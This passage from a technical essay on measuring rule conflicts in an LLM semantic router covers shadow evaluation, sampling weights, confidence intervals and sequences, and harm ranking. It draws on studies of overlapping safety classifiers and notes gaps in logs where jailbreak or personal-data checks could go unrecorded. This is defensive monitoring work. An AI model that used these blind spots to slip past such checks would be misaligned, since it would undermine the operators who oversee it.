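An engine that stops at the first matching rule has the same effect. It checks science only if mathematics hasn't fired, so it records a co-firing rate of zero however much the two overlap. The white paper's formal algorithm checks every rule, but a later passage describes stopping at the first match. In both versions the router scores its signals first, so an operator can still work out which losing rules would have fired. Liu and colleagues suggest an optimisation that would evaluate the most informative signals first and stop once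 the route was settled, which would make this impossible.

The router already skips any type of signal that no rule uses, which according to Liu and colleagues cuts the time spent on signals by 50–70% in typical configurations. This doesn't affect pairs of existing rules, but an operator who wants to add a rule based on an unused signal has no history to test it on. A rule author can also restrict a signal to certain queries, for example so that the router estimates the difficulty of code only when the subject is computer science.

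Caches can also leave gaps in the record. The router looks for a stored answer after it has scored the signals and picked a rule, so queries answered from its own cache can still have complete records. A cache in front of the router would keep repeated queries from reaching it, and they would go unrecorded. A monitor that relied on the response headers in vLLM Semantic Router's *VSR Decision Tracking Headers* would also miss repeated queries, because the version described there leaves the headers off cached and unsuccessful responses. Popular questions would then be underrepresented, and if one of them were a homework problem that set off two rules, the measured co-firing rate would be too low.

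Some records get lost. vLLM Semantic Router's *router replay* (2026), a bug report also from July, warns that some stores confirm a write before the data is safe and that errors can go unnoticed. Operators can detect missing records by comparing the number of records with an independent count of requests. In the set-up described earlier, agentgateway handles the traffic and produces its own telemetry, which could supply that count.

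### Shadow evaluation and weights

Shadow evaluation fills most of these gaps. The operator selects live queries at random, runs every signal and rule on them, and stores the results without changing what the user receives. Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, use a similar method to learn which language model answers best. They audit a random share of prompts by sending them to all approved models, give every prompt a fixed minimum chance of selection, and suggest a separate budget for the audits. In their experiment on simulated traffic, they audited 28% of requests after a warm-up period. Auditing rules takes much less compute per query because it runs only small classifiers instead of several language models.

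The chances of selection don't have to be equal, but the operator has to know them and none can be zero. Blocked requests are a natural group to sample more heavily, because they are rare and mistakes about them matter. The operator then has to weight each record by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated number of co-firings = Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

The sum runs over the sampled queries, where yᵢ is 1 if both rules fired on query i and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is that query's chance of selection. If both rules fired on a query with a 1% chance of selection, that query adds 100 to the sum when it is sampled and 0 when it isn't, so on average it adds 1, which is the correct count.

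Suppose a jailbreak rule blocks requests, a coding rule sends them to a coding model, and the router applies whichever rule has the higher score. Out of a million queries a day, the router blocks 50,000. Both rules fire on 10,000 of the blocked requests and on 1,900 of the others, so the true co-firing rate is 1.19%. The operator samples blocked requests at 10% and the rest at 1%. An average sample looks like this:

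| | Blocked | Not blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live queries | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Live co-firings | 10,000 | 1,900 | 11,900 |
| Sampled queries | 5,000 | 9,500 | 14,500 |
| Sampled co-firings | 1,000 | 19 | 1,019 |
| Weight per record | 10 | 100 | |
| Weighted co-firings | 10,000 | 1,900 | 11,900 |

Without the weights, the co-firing rate appears to be 7.0% (1,019 out of 14,500), almost six times the true figure. The most worrying cases, in which the coding rule wins and a suspected jailbreak reaches the coding model, make up 16% of all co-firings but only 1.9% of those in the unweighted sample. An operator who forgot the weights would conclude that conflicts are common but nearly always end in a block.

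The weights remove the bias, but the estimate still varies by chance. Only 19 sampled records represent the 1,900 unblocked cases, so one record more or fewer changes the estimate by 100.

When the system draws the sample also matters. llm-d, a system for serving language models, traces 10% of requests by default. It decides whether to trace a request when the request enters the gateway, and passes that decision to the other components. Nobody knows at that point whether a rule will block the request, so llm-d can't trace blocked requests at a higher rate. If an operator then shadow-evaluates a random tenth of the traced requests, each incoming request has a 1% chance of selection, so each selected request has a weight of 100, not 10. llm-d also follows the sampling decision of any traced service that calls it. If that service traces mainly failed requests, the sample will also consist mainly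 of failed requests.

Requests that the gateway rejects before they reach the router cannot be sampled, and weighting the sample cannot correct for their absence. The co-firing rate therefore describes only the traffic that the router classifies.

### Cost, delay and privacy

Shadow evaluations need little computing time. Liu and colleagues ran subject, jailbreak and personal-data classifiers together on an AMD MI300X graphics processor, which took 19 milliseconds for a 512-token prompt. At that speed, the 14,500 shadow evaluations in the example would take less than five minutes of processor time a day. When they run matters more than the total, because the median time rose to 142 milliseconds with 20 simultaneous requests. A burst of shadow evaluations could therefore slow down live queries on the same processor, so running them on another machine or at a quieter hour is safer. Writing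 the logs adds little delay by comparison. The tracing guide gives the added delay as 1–2% if the router traces every request and 0.1–0.2% if it traces a tenth, but doesn't explain how the developers obtained these figures.

Evaluating queries later requires storing their text, at least temporarily. Some of the router's jailbreak and personal-data signals read earlier messages in the conversation, so the last message alone may not reproduce the live score. Router Replay omits the text of requests and responses by default. If an operator turns text capture on, the default limit is 4,096 bytes for each, so a long prompt would lose most of its text and might get a different score on the second run. Running the shadow evaluation immediately and keeping only the scores avoids these problems, but then the operator can't test a new classifier on old queries. A reasonable compromise is to keep scores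 for all sampled queries and text for a small random subset, with an early deletion date.

The scores are sensitive too. A record could reveal that a session triggered a signal for medical professionals or contained personal data. Session keys should be random or scrambled with a secret, and the records should expire. Bifrost, another AI gateway, can store its logs in a ClickHouse database that deletes them after a set number of days. The Semantic Router's persistent stores can also have an expiry time.

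Envoy AI Gateway uses a tracing standard that covers the prompt, model settings, token counts and response, with controls for redacting sensitive parts. These traces describe the call to the model, so an operator would have to rerun the classifiers on stored prompts to get co-firing rates, and any redaction could change the scores. Hivenet separates the metrics that its router uses for trends and alerts from structured audit records of individual requests. Scores and rule firings would fit best in the audit records, because metrics combine requests and traces often cover only a sample.

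## Estimating how often two rules fire together

Liu and colleagues want a monitor to estimate the probability that two rules fire together on production traffic. The simplest estimate is x/n, where n is the number of sampled queries on which the monitor evaluated both rules and x is the number on which both fired. A query with a missing score belongs in neither count. If 2,000 of 10,000 records lack the science score and both rules fired on 40 of the other 8,000, the estimate is 0.5%, not 0.4%. This assumes that the incomplete records resemble the rest.

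### The margin of error

Suppose an operator draws 10,000 queries at random, all fully scored, and both rules fire on 40 of them. The estimated rate of both rules firing together is 0.4%, or 4,000 queries a day on a service that receives a million. A second sample would probably give a slightly different number, so the operator needs an interval around the estimate.

The textbook formula, the Wald interval, is p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the estimate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It works acceptably here but fails for rarer pairs. With no co-firings, it shrinks to a single point at zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the rules never fire together. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the condition under which the interval's lower end falls below zero. In a large sample, this happens with one to three co-firings.

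The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

A 95% Wilson interval gives a range for the true rate at which two rules fire together. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains that its midpoint is the rate one would get by adding about four imaginary observations to the sample, half of them successes (here, co-firings). If both rules fire on 40 of 10,000 sampled queries, the interval runs from 0.29% to 0.54%, or 2,900 to 5,400 co-firings a day at one million queries a day. If they never fire together in the sample, the interval runs from zero to 0.04%.

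In Anglin's simulations, the Wald interval was among the least accurate methods, and the Wilson interval was clearly better. Bowyer and colleagues found that, with 100 observations, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and they also recommend Wilson. Neither study simulated rates as low as 0.4%, but the Wald interval is least accurate for rates near 0 and 1, so the case for Wilson should be stronger here.

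An operator can also use the interval to apply Liu and colleagues' definition of a probable conflict, which requires co-firing on a "non-trivial" fraction of inputs. If the operator counts 0.1% as non-trivial, this pair qualifies, because its whole interval lies above 0.1%. A pair with 12 co-firings in the same sample has an estimate above 0.1% but doesn't clearly qualify, because its interval starts at 0.07%.

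### Comparing the rate with chance

As the limits given earlier imply, two rules that fire on 5% and 4% of traffic could co-fire on anything from 0% to 4% of it. If they fired independently, the rate would be 5% × 4% = 0.2%. The observed 0.4% is twice that, and this ratio is a useful second measure:

independence ratio = co-firing rate / (rate of rule A × rate of rule B)

A ratio near 1 suggests that the rules are unrelated and fire together only by chance. A much higher ratio suggests that they respond to the same features of a query, and a ratio below 1 suggests that they tend to fire on different queries. Uncertainty in the co-firing count makes the ratio uncertain too. With 40 co-firings, and single-rule rates known precisely from all traffic, the ratio lies between about 1.5 and 2.7.

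Conditional rates are easier to interpret. Rule B fires on 0.4/5, or 8%, of the queries on which rule A fires. Rule A fires on 0.4/4, or 10%, of the queries on which rule B fires. If A has the higher priority, it overrides B on that 10%.

The same co-firing rate can represent very different shares of each rule's queries. Suppose A fires on 5% of traffic, B fires on 0.5%, and both fire on 0.4%. A shares 8% of its queries with B, which A's owner might never notice, but B loses 80% of its queries to A. This is close to structural shadowing, where a rule never receives a query, but checking the written policy would not reveal it.

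### Overlap that researchers have measured

The closest available evidence comes from two papers that show how often safety classifiers fire together.

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 to people who agreed to have their conversations recorded. They ran two toxicity classifiers, Detoxify and OpenAI's Moderation API, on the more than 2.5 million exchanges they collected. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages and Moderation flagged 6.05%. Both flagged 3.73%, which is 7.6 times the rate expected if the two classifiers flagged messages independently.

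The overlap is still modest for two classifiers that both look for toxicity. Moderation flagged fewer than half of the messages that Detoxify flagged. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each classifier was missing real cases.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven safety monitors on 10,000 harmless prompts from the same corpus. Four monitors read the prompt's text, and three read the internal activations of the language model that they protect. Karne set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of the prompts, then measured how many prompts at least one monitor in each pair flagged. For the 21 pairs, this was between 1.5% and 1.9%. Two monitors that never agreed would flag 2% between them, so the shortfall is the overlap:

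| Flagged by at least one | Flagged by both | Number of pairs | Independence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | 0.1% | 2 | 10 |
| 1.8% | 0.2% | 9 | 20 |
| 1.7% | 0.3% | 6 | 30 |
| 1.6% | 0.4% | 3 | 40 |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 1 | 50 |

If two monitors each flagged 1% of prompts independently, both would flag about one prompt in 10,000. The real pairs both flagged roughly 10 to 50 in 10,000. These figures are imprecise because Karne rounds the combined rates to a tenth of a percentage point, so an overlap of 0.1% could be between 0.05% and 0.15%. One monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, also gives scores so close to 1 that numerical noise determines some of its verdicts, and its own rate may not be exactly 1%. Excluding the six pairs that include it doesn't change the range.

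The largest overlap was between two text classifiers, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. All three pairs of activation-based monitors overlapped on 0.4%, more than any pair of one text monitor and one activation-based monitor. Monitors with the same type of input seem to make more of the same mistakes.

These results also show a weakness of the independence ratio. The typical pair in Karne's test has a ratio of 20, and the two toxicity classifiers have a ratio of 7.6. But when one of Karne's typical monitors flags a prompt, the other also flags it 20% of the time, compared with 46% or 62% for the toxicity classifiers, depending on which one flagged the prompt. The toxicity classifiers overlap far more by this measure, but their ratio is lower because it can't exceed 1 divided by the higher of the two single rates. That limit is 12 for them and 100 for monitors that each flag 1% of prompts. An operator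 who ranked pairs by ratio alone would therefore put pairs of rare rules at the top.

Neither paper's figures are a good estimate for a router. All of these classifiers detect harmful content, whereas conflicting rules usually have different purposes. Karne's prompts also exclude conversations flagged as toxic, which are the most likely to set off two safety monitors.

Even for the same monitors, the figures depend on the traffic. Karne found that the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts from another chat corpus, LMSYS-Chat-1M, instead of 1%. The change in co-firing can't be calculated from the individual rates alone. Suppose both monitors in a typical pair go from 1% to 2%. Co-firing doubles from 0.2% to 0.4% if the conditional rate stays at 20%, but quadruples to 0.8% if the independence ratio stays at 20. Finding out which is closer requires counting joint firings on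 the new traffic.

### Groups hidden in the average

One customer might account for half of an overall co-firing rate of 0.4%. Suppose a customer sends 2% of all queries and the rules co-fire on 10% of them. The rate for everyone else is then about 0.2%. A sample of 10,000 queries would include about 200 from this customer, and the rules would co-fire on about 20 of those. The Wilson interval for 20 out of 200 is 6.6% to 14.9%, so even this small subsample clearly shows the problem if somebody looks at it separately.

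*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows how much firing rates can differ between groups of users. The researchers ran Detoxify and Moderation on conversations that users of five chatbots had shared publicly. Detoxify flagged 2.8% of user messages on Perplexity and 5.2% on Grok, while Moderation flagged 1.3% and 4.0%. If the classifiers fired independently, both would flag the same message 0.04% of the time on Perplexity and 0.21% on Grok, more than five times the rate. The classifiers also rank the platforms differently. Detoxify flagged more user messages on Claude than on any other platform, while Moderation's rate there was slightly below its overall average, although the Claude sample was small.

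The rate is harder to estimate for rare languages. In Zhao and colleagues' corpus, English made up 53% of exchanges and German 1.3%, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 130 in German. If the two rules never fired together in those 130, the true rate for German could still be as high as 2.9%, seven times the overall rate in the example. An operator who wants a useful estimate for German has to sample more German exchanges, then reduce their weight when estimating the overall rate.

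### Sessions and copied prompts

The intervals so far assume that each query is a separate piece of evidence, but queries from the same conversation aren't. If a student asks about quantum tunnelling and both rules fire, the next question will probably be about quantum mechanics too.

Suppose the sample consists of 500 complete sessions of 20 queries each, and the correlation between two queries in a session is 0.5. This is a strong dependence: if one query co-fires, any other query in that session has about a 50% chance of co-firing, compared with 0.4% for a query picked at random. Bowyer and colleagues describe a correction that adds a term to the variance for every pair of observations in the same cluster. For sessions of equal size m and correlation ρ, the correction multiplies the variance by

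1 + (m − 1)ρ

which is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5 here. The 10,000 queries are therefore worth about 950 independent ones. Using 950 in the Wilson formula gives an interval from 0.15% to 1.05%, or 1,500 to 10,500 co-firings a day. The estimate is still 0.4%, but the interval is more than three times as wide.

How the operator draws the sample matters as much as how users behave. If the same 10,000 queries are a random 1% of a million, then on average only 0.19 of the other 19 queries in a sampled query's session are also in the sample. The variance increases by a factor of about 1.1, and the effective sample size is about 9,100. Sampling single queries is therefore better for estimating a rate, because whole sessions require more queries for the same precision. Whole sessions are useful for studying how conflicts develop during a conversation.

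Conversations averaged 2.5 exchanges in Zhao and colleagues' corpus, and about 3.7% of them went beyond 10. In Yan and colleagues' corpus, the average ranged from 1.4 exchanges on Perplexity to 5.3 on ChatGPT. Averages understate the problem, because a long conversation contributes more queries and more pairs of related queries.

When sessions differ in length, an operator can use a cluster bootstrap instead of the formula. The software draws 500 sessions at random from the 500 in the sample, allowing repeats, and calculates the co-firing rate. It repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how language models reason in games, cluster bootstrap intervals were typically 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals that ignored the clusters. That difference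 in width corresponds to a sample about 17 times smaller.

The bootstrap also has limits when the co-firings come from only a few sessions. If all 40 came from three sessions, about 5% of the redrawn samples would contain none of those sessions, so the interval would start at zero. That is reasonable, because three sessions provide little evidence. Anglin adds that the number of clusters matters as well as the effective sample size. Its effect is negligible with 500 sessions, but if all the traffic came from 10 customers, the operator should use a multiplier of 2.26 instead of 1.96.

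Session keys don't capture the dependence between identical prompts sent by different users. Zhao and colleagues found many exact copies of jailbreak prompts circulating online, the most common of which appeared 3,903 times, from 211 users. A classifier that always gives the same text the same score will fire on all copies of a prompt or none. If a prompt like this triggers two rules, thousands of co-firings may amount to one piece of evidence about how the rules behave, even though the router has to handle each one. Grouping identical prompts before calculating the interval would account for this.

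### Rare pairs

The precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of co-firings. Estimating a rate to within 10% of its value takes about 384 co-firings. That requires scoring 96,000 random queries for a pair that co-fires on 0.4% of queries, and 3.8 million for a pair that co-fires on 0.01%, which is almost four days of traffic on the example service.

The operator can often get a much more precise estimate by using a score that is already available. Suppose the router computes a mathematics score for every query but a science score for only some. The two rules can fire together only when the mathematics rule fires, so the operator needs to run the science classifier only on queries where it does. The mathematics rule fires on 50,000 of the million daily queries. If the operator samples 10,000 of these and the science rule also fires on 800, or 8%, the estimate is 4,000 co-firings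 a day. The interval is 3,700 to 4,300, compared with 2,900 to 5,400 when the operator spread the same number of evaluations over all traffic.

If the operator may lower the mathematics threshold from 0.5 to 0.45, the sample should also include queries that scored between those values. These queries deserve extra attention anyway, because calibration conflicts occur near category boundaries, and a small change in the classifier could push many of these queries over the threshold.

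If neither score is available, the operator can select likely candidates with a measure that takes less compute, such as similarity to past co-firings. This measure will miss some co-firings, so the operator also has to give the remaining queries some chance of selection and weight the records as before. Large weights can make the estimate unstable. If the operator samples the unlikely queries at 0.1% and finds one co-firing among them, that record counts as 1,000 co-firings and raises the estimate by 0.1 percentage points. It is usually better to sample the unlikely group a little more heavily than to accept such jumps.

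### Checking 1,225 pairs

With 50 rules, there are 1,225 pairs, each with its own interval. If each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true rate, about 61 will miss it. This matters a great deal to an operator who scans the whole list for the worst pair, but not to one who chose a single pair beforehand.

Suppose all 1,225 pairs co-fire on 0.1% of queries. In a sample of 10,000 queries, each pair will co-fire 10 times on average, but if the counts vary independently, the highest will probably be about 22. The operator would then conclude that this pair conflicts about twice as often as the others. Measuring the top few pairs again on a fresh sample corrects this with little extra work, because the new counts weren't used to select the pairs.

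For the intervals to hold for all pairs at once, the operator can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error by 1,225, so each interval needs about 99.996% confidence. The Wilson formula uses an approximation that is poor at such high confidence levels when counts are small, so the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which Anglin describes as conservative, is safer. For 40 co-firings in 10,000, it runs from 0.19% to 0.73%, only about twice as wide as the original interval.

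The Šidák correction is a slightly less strict alternative. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* points out that it needs independent statistics, whereas Bonferroni works with any kind of dependence. Pairs of rules are not independent, since each rule belongs to 49 pairs and all pairs use the same queries. Assuming independence would also gain very little, because Šidák would allow each interval an error of 0.00419% instead of 0.00408%.

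Reducing the number of pairs is better. Two rules with the same action can't conflict, so the operator can leave those pairs out. If the 50 rules send queries to five models, with 10 rules for each, only 1,000 of the 1,225 pairs have different actions. The operator can also remove pairs that a logic solver has proved disjoint. Dividing traffic by language or customer increases the number of comparisons. With 10 languages, 1,225 pairs become 12,250 comparisons.

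The share of queries on which at least one conflicting pair fires is a single number, so it avoids the problem of handling many pairs at once. The operator has to count it directly from the firing records, because adding up the pairwise rates can count a query more than once when three or more rules fire on it.

### Looking at the results every day

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. A live monitor updates its estimate continually, and someone may act as soon as the interval looks alarming. Each update is another chance for the interval to miss the true rate. With 10 equally spaced checks of a growing sample, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 19%, not 5%, and it rises with more checks.

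A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define it as a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however long the series runs. An ordinary interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at each sample size taken separately. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) expresses this difference formally by moving the condition "for every t" inside the probability statement. The operator can therefore check the results after every query and stop whenever they seem clear.

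*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) explains one way to build such a sequence. For each possible co-firing rate, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that rate. If the rate is correct, the bets are fair and the gambler can't expect to profit. If the gambler makes a large profit anyway, the rate is probably wrong, and the monitor removes it from the interval.

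For a candidate rate of 0.1%, the gambler might choose a bet that quadruples the money whenever the rules co-fire and loses 0.3% of it on every other query. If the true rate is 0.1%, the average gain is about zero, because 0.001 × 4 + 0.999 × 0.997 ≈ 1. If the true rate is 0.4%, the money tends to grow, passing 20 units after roughly 1,200 queries, about five of which trigger both rules.

The limit of 20 comes from Ville's inequality. In a fair game in which the gambler can't go into debt, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 is at most 1/20. The monitor removes a rate once the gambler reaches 20 times the starting money, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever removing the true rate. The size of each bet may depend on earlier queries but not on the query that decides it.

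A single size of bet works well against some rates and badly against others, so a practical method spreads the money over many. With x co-firings in n queries, the gambler's wealth in the game against rate m can be

wealth(m) = ∫ pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ w(p) dp / (mˣ(1 − m)ⁿ⁻ˣ)

where w is a set of weights on possible true rates p that the operator chooses before seeing any data. If the weights follow a Beta(1, 250) distribution, which has a mean of about 0.4%, then 40 co-firings in 10,000 queries give an interval from 0.23% to 0.63%. It is 1.6 times as wide as the Wilson interval, in return for unlimited looks. To cover all 1,225 pairs as well, the operator raises the limit from 20 to 24,500, and the interval becomes 0.16% to 0.79%.

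The choice of method matters more for rare events than for common ones. Howard and colleagues simulated an event with a probability of 1%. A method that assumed only that each observation lies between 0 and 1 gave intervals that were far too wide. Another put the estimated variance into a formula for normal data and gave intervals that were too narrow, so they missed the true value too often. Methods designed for yes-or-no data, or for an estimated variance, did well. Their simplest closed formula is still loose at these rates, giving an interval of 0% to 0.83% for the 40 co-firings.

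Operators also have to decide which sample size matters most, since a sequence can't be as narrow as possible at every size. A rough guess is enough. For one common type of sequence, Howard and colleagues calculate that the multiplier that replaces 1.96 is about 3.0 at the sample size the operator tuned it for, and 3.6 at a sample 100 times as large.

Related queries are still a problem for confidence sequences. The betting method assumes that the next query has the same chance of triggering both rules, whatever came before it. In the middle of a conversation about quantum mechanics, that chance is different, so a gambler could make money even when betting against the true rate. The simplest remedy is to use one randomly chosen query per session. This gives short and long sessions equal weight, so the result may differ from the share of all queries that trigger both rules.

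Sampling records at unequal rates requires another adjustment, because the weighted values are no longer just zeros and ones. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) introduces approximate confidence sequences that also work for estimates with inverse-probability weights. The approximation requires a large sample, which for a rare pair of rules should mean many co-firings, not just many queries.

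Howard and colleagues prove that one of their confidence sequences remains valid when the rate changes, but it then covers the average rate since the monitor started. If a pair co-fires on 0.4% of queries for 90 days and on 0.8% for the next 10, with equal traffic each day, the average is only 0.44%. An operator could follow the current rate by using only the last week of data, but would lose the guarantee that the interval holds however often it is checked, a limitation that *Online Shift Detection* notes for its own sliding windows.

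## Telling harmful conflicts from harmless overlap

A high co-firing rate doesn't prove that anything is wrong. The tunnelling question involves both mathematics and science, and the decision tree from Liu and colleagues selects the physics model only when both signals fire. If two safety rules both block a request, it usually doesn't matter which one takes precedence.

An overlap between two blocking rules can matter if they block in different ways. In the policy format that Baracaldo and colleagues designed, each risk has its own type of reply, such as an explicit refusal or a polite redirection, and its own exception code, which other software can use to handle the violation. Suppose a user asks for help with threatening a competitor's staff. A rule about competitors would politely change the subject, while a rule about violence would refuse and raise an alert. If the competitor rule takes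 precedence, the user still gets no help, but nobody receives an alert. An operator who wants to drop harmless pairs from the list therefore has to compare the rules' complete actions.

### Ranking pairs by harm

For the pairs that remain, a simple measure of severity is

expected harm = co-firing rate × share wrongly resolved × cost of an error.

A co-firing is wrongly resolved if the policy's author would have wanted a different action for that query. In access control, a reviewer can often decide this from the query and the policy. Routing is harder to judge because the model that wasn't chosen might not have given a better answer. The operator can send a sample of co-fired queries to both models and count a query as wrongly resolved only if the other model's answer was clearly better.

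The figures below are hypothetical and assume a service that receives a million queries a day. One unit of harm is the harm from sending one question to the wrong model.

| Pair (winner first) | Co-firings a day | Wrongly resolved | Cost of an error | Harm a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science | 4,000 | 30% | 1 | 1,200 |
| Coding, customer support | 200 | 50% | 50 | 5,000 |
| Jailbreak, personal data (same block) | 3,000 | 0% | 20 | 0 |

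The coding and customer-support pair co-fires least but does the most harm, because the coding rule skips the checks for personal data. This ranking assumes that a skipped privacy check is 50 times as harmful as a badly routed question, which is a guess. The pair would still rank above mathematics and science at any multiple above 12, since 200 × 50% × 12 = 1,200, the total for mathematics and science. The operator therefore only needs to judge whether a skipped privacy check is worse than 12 badly routed questions.

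Some pairs of rules can cause two kinds of error. When a jailbreak rule and a coding rule both fire on a request, the router may block a harmless coding question or let an attack through. Each error needs its own share of these requests and its own harm score. The operator multiplies the share by the score for each error, then adds the two results.

### The soft-shadowing rate

The co-firing rate comes straight from the firing records, but the share wrongly resolved requires somebody's judgement. The scores can suggest where to look first. For a margin m that the operator chooses, the soft-shadowing rate is

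number of co-firings with (loser's score − winner's score) ≥ m, divided by the number of all co-firings.

The tunnelling query has a gap of 0.37, so it counts at a margin of 0.2 but not at 0.4. If a rule requires several signals, their lowest score is a sensible one to compare, because a match can't be more certain than its weakest condition.

Subtracting one signal's score from another's is meaningful only if both scores measure the same thing. Suppose an embedding signal with a cosine similarity of 0.78 beats a classifier with a score of 0.70, a margin of 0.08. If only 55% of queries with that similarity belong to the embedding signal's category, while 90% of queries with that classifier score belong to the classifier's category, the classifier's category is the more likely match by 35 percentage points. The operator can correct for this by calibrating both signals, which means replacing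 each score with the share of labelled queries at that score that belong to the category. The labelled queries should be co-firings, because a classifier can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong where two rules overlap.

A large gap between scores can also be intentional. If a jailbreak signal has a calibrated score of 0.66 and a coding signal has 0.98, the request is probably both a coding question and an attack. Blocking it is right if missing an attack is more than about half as bad as blocking an innocent request, because the request has a 66% chance of being an attack and a 34% chance of being innocent. The soft-shadowing rate is therefore most useful for pairs of rules whose errors are about equally harmful, such as two rules that route requests to different models.

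### Two bounds for exclusive categories

If two categories are truly exclusive, the firing records show something about errors without any labels. A query can belong to at most one of the categories, so whenever both rules fire, at least one of them is wrong. It follows that

co-firing rate ≤ false positives of rule A + false positives of rule B,

where both kinds of false positive are shares of all traffic. If the rules co-fire on 0.4% of queries, their false positives must add up to at least 0.4%. At least one rule must then account for 0.2%. If rule A fires on 5% of traffic and rule B on 4%, either at least 4% of A's firings are false or at least 5% of B's are.

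The true error rates could be much higher, because the co-firing count leaves out false positives such as a physics question that fires only the mathematics rule. The bound also doesn't show which rule is making the errors.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) starts from the same observation. Its example is from NELL, a program that sorts noun phrases into categories. If one classifier labels a phrase a city and another labels it an animal, at least one is wrong.

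The scores provide a further check. *Active Learning amidst Logical Knowledge* (2017) notes that, for exclusive categories, the probability that none of them applies is 1 minus the sum of their probabilities. This can't be negative, so the true probabilities can add up to no more than 1. Let a and b be the true shares of co-fired queries that belong to each category, and let s and t be the two signals' average scores on those queries. Their combined overconfidence is

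(s − a) + (t − b) = s + t − (a + b) ≥ s + t − 1.

For a group of queries that all score 0.52 for mathematics and 0.89 for science, the result is at least 0.41. If 7% of them were mathematics and 93% were science, the mathematics score would be 0.45 too high and the science score 0.04 too low, a net excess of 0.41. If some belonged to neither category, the net excess would be higher.

The same calculation works for a day's traffic. If the two scores add up to 1.25 on average across 4,000 co-firings, they imply 5,000 category memberships. If the categories are exclusive, 4,000 queries can have at most 4,000 memberships, so the scores overstate the total by at least 1,000. Platanios and colleagues use the same quantity for individual items when they define a soft version of "P and Q" as P + Q − 1, or 0 if that is negative. These calculations don't apply to raw cosine similarities.

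Both bounds fail if the categories overlap. If 3,000 of the 4,000 co-fired queries are both mathematics and science, the rules are right to fire together on those, and the guaranteed number of false positives falls from 4,000 to 1,000. If a share d of co-fired queries belongs to both categories, the bound on overconfidence becomes s + t − 1 − d. For scores of 0.52 and 0.89, this bound falls to zero once 41% of the queries belong to both. A high value therefore means either the classifiers are overconfident or the author was wrong to declare the categories disjoint. People have to read some of the queries to find out which.

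If the two thresholds add up to less than 1, accurate scores can make both signals fire even when the categories are exclusive. With both thresholds at 0.4, for example, queries could score 0.45 for mathematics and 0.48 for science, and among many such queries 45% might be mathematics, 48% science and 7% neither. Every co-firing would still include a false positive, but better calibration wouldn't prevent it. The operator would have to raise a threshold or choose the signal with the higher score. If the thresholds add up to more than 1, accurate scores for exclusive categories can never produce a co-firing, so each co-firing is evidence that a classifier is overconfident or that the categories were wrongly declared exclusive.

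### Estimating accuracy from agreement

A related problem arises in weak supervision, where researchers label training data with many rough rules, called labelling functions, instead of by hand. These functions overlap and conflict, but researchers can use the pattern of agreement among them to estimate how accurate each one is without knowing the correct labels.

*Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) describes each labelling function by its chance of labelling an item at all and its chance of being correct when it does. The basic model assumes that both classes are equally common and that the functions label independently once the true class is fixed, so if a query really is mathematics, an error by one detector does not make an error by another more likely. Software then finds the accuracies that best explain the observed labels. The proof that this works requires the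 real data to fit the model. For training a classifier on the results, the proof also requires that an item's features give no further information about its class once the functions' labels are known.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, reduce the calculation to a formula for three detectors of the same category. They put accuracy on a scale from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with 0 for guessing. If two detectors err independently, the product of their accuracies on this scale equals their rate of agreement minus their rate of disagreement. Three detectors give three such equations:

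a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.32, a₂a₃ = 0.24.

The solution is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the detectors are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. This assumes they do better than chance, since reversing all three signs would fit equally well. Two detectors aren't enough, because a product of 0.48 could come from accuracies of 90% and 80% or from 98% and 75%.

A mathematics signal and a science signal can't replace two of these detectors, because they detect different subjects. To use the method, an operator would need three detectors of mathematics, perhaps a keyword list, an embedding signal and a classifier. Multiplying the accuracies also works only if each detector is about as accurate on mathematics queries as on all others. This is doubtful for a rare category, where a detector that never fires would be right on almost every query while missing every mathematics query.

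Independence is the more dangerous assumption. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example with ten labelling functions. Five always vote the same way and are right half the time, while the other five err independently and are right 99% of the time. A model that assumes independence estimates that the five identical functions are 100% accurate and the five good ones 50%. The Snorkel software is designed to learn such correlations from the data. Fu and colleagues' method lets the user specify them, but still needs suitable sets of three independent detectors. According to *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (2022), labelling functions are often dependent in practice, and some methods ignore this.

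Karne's results for similar monitors suggest that a router's signals are also likely to be dependent, especially if several of them use the same underlying model.

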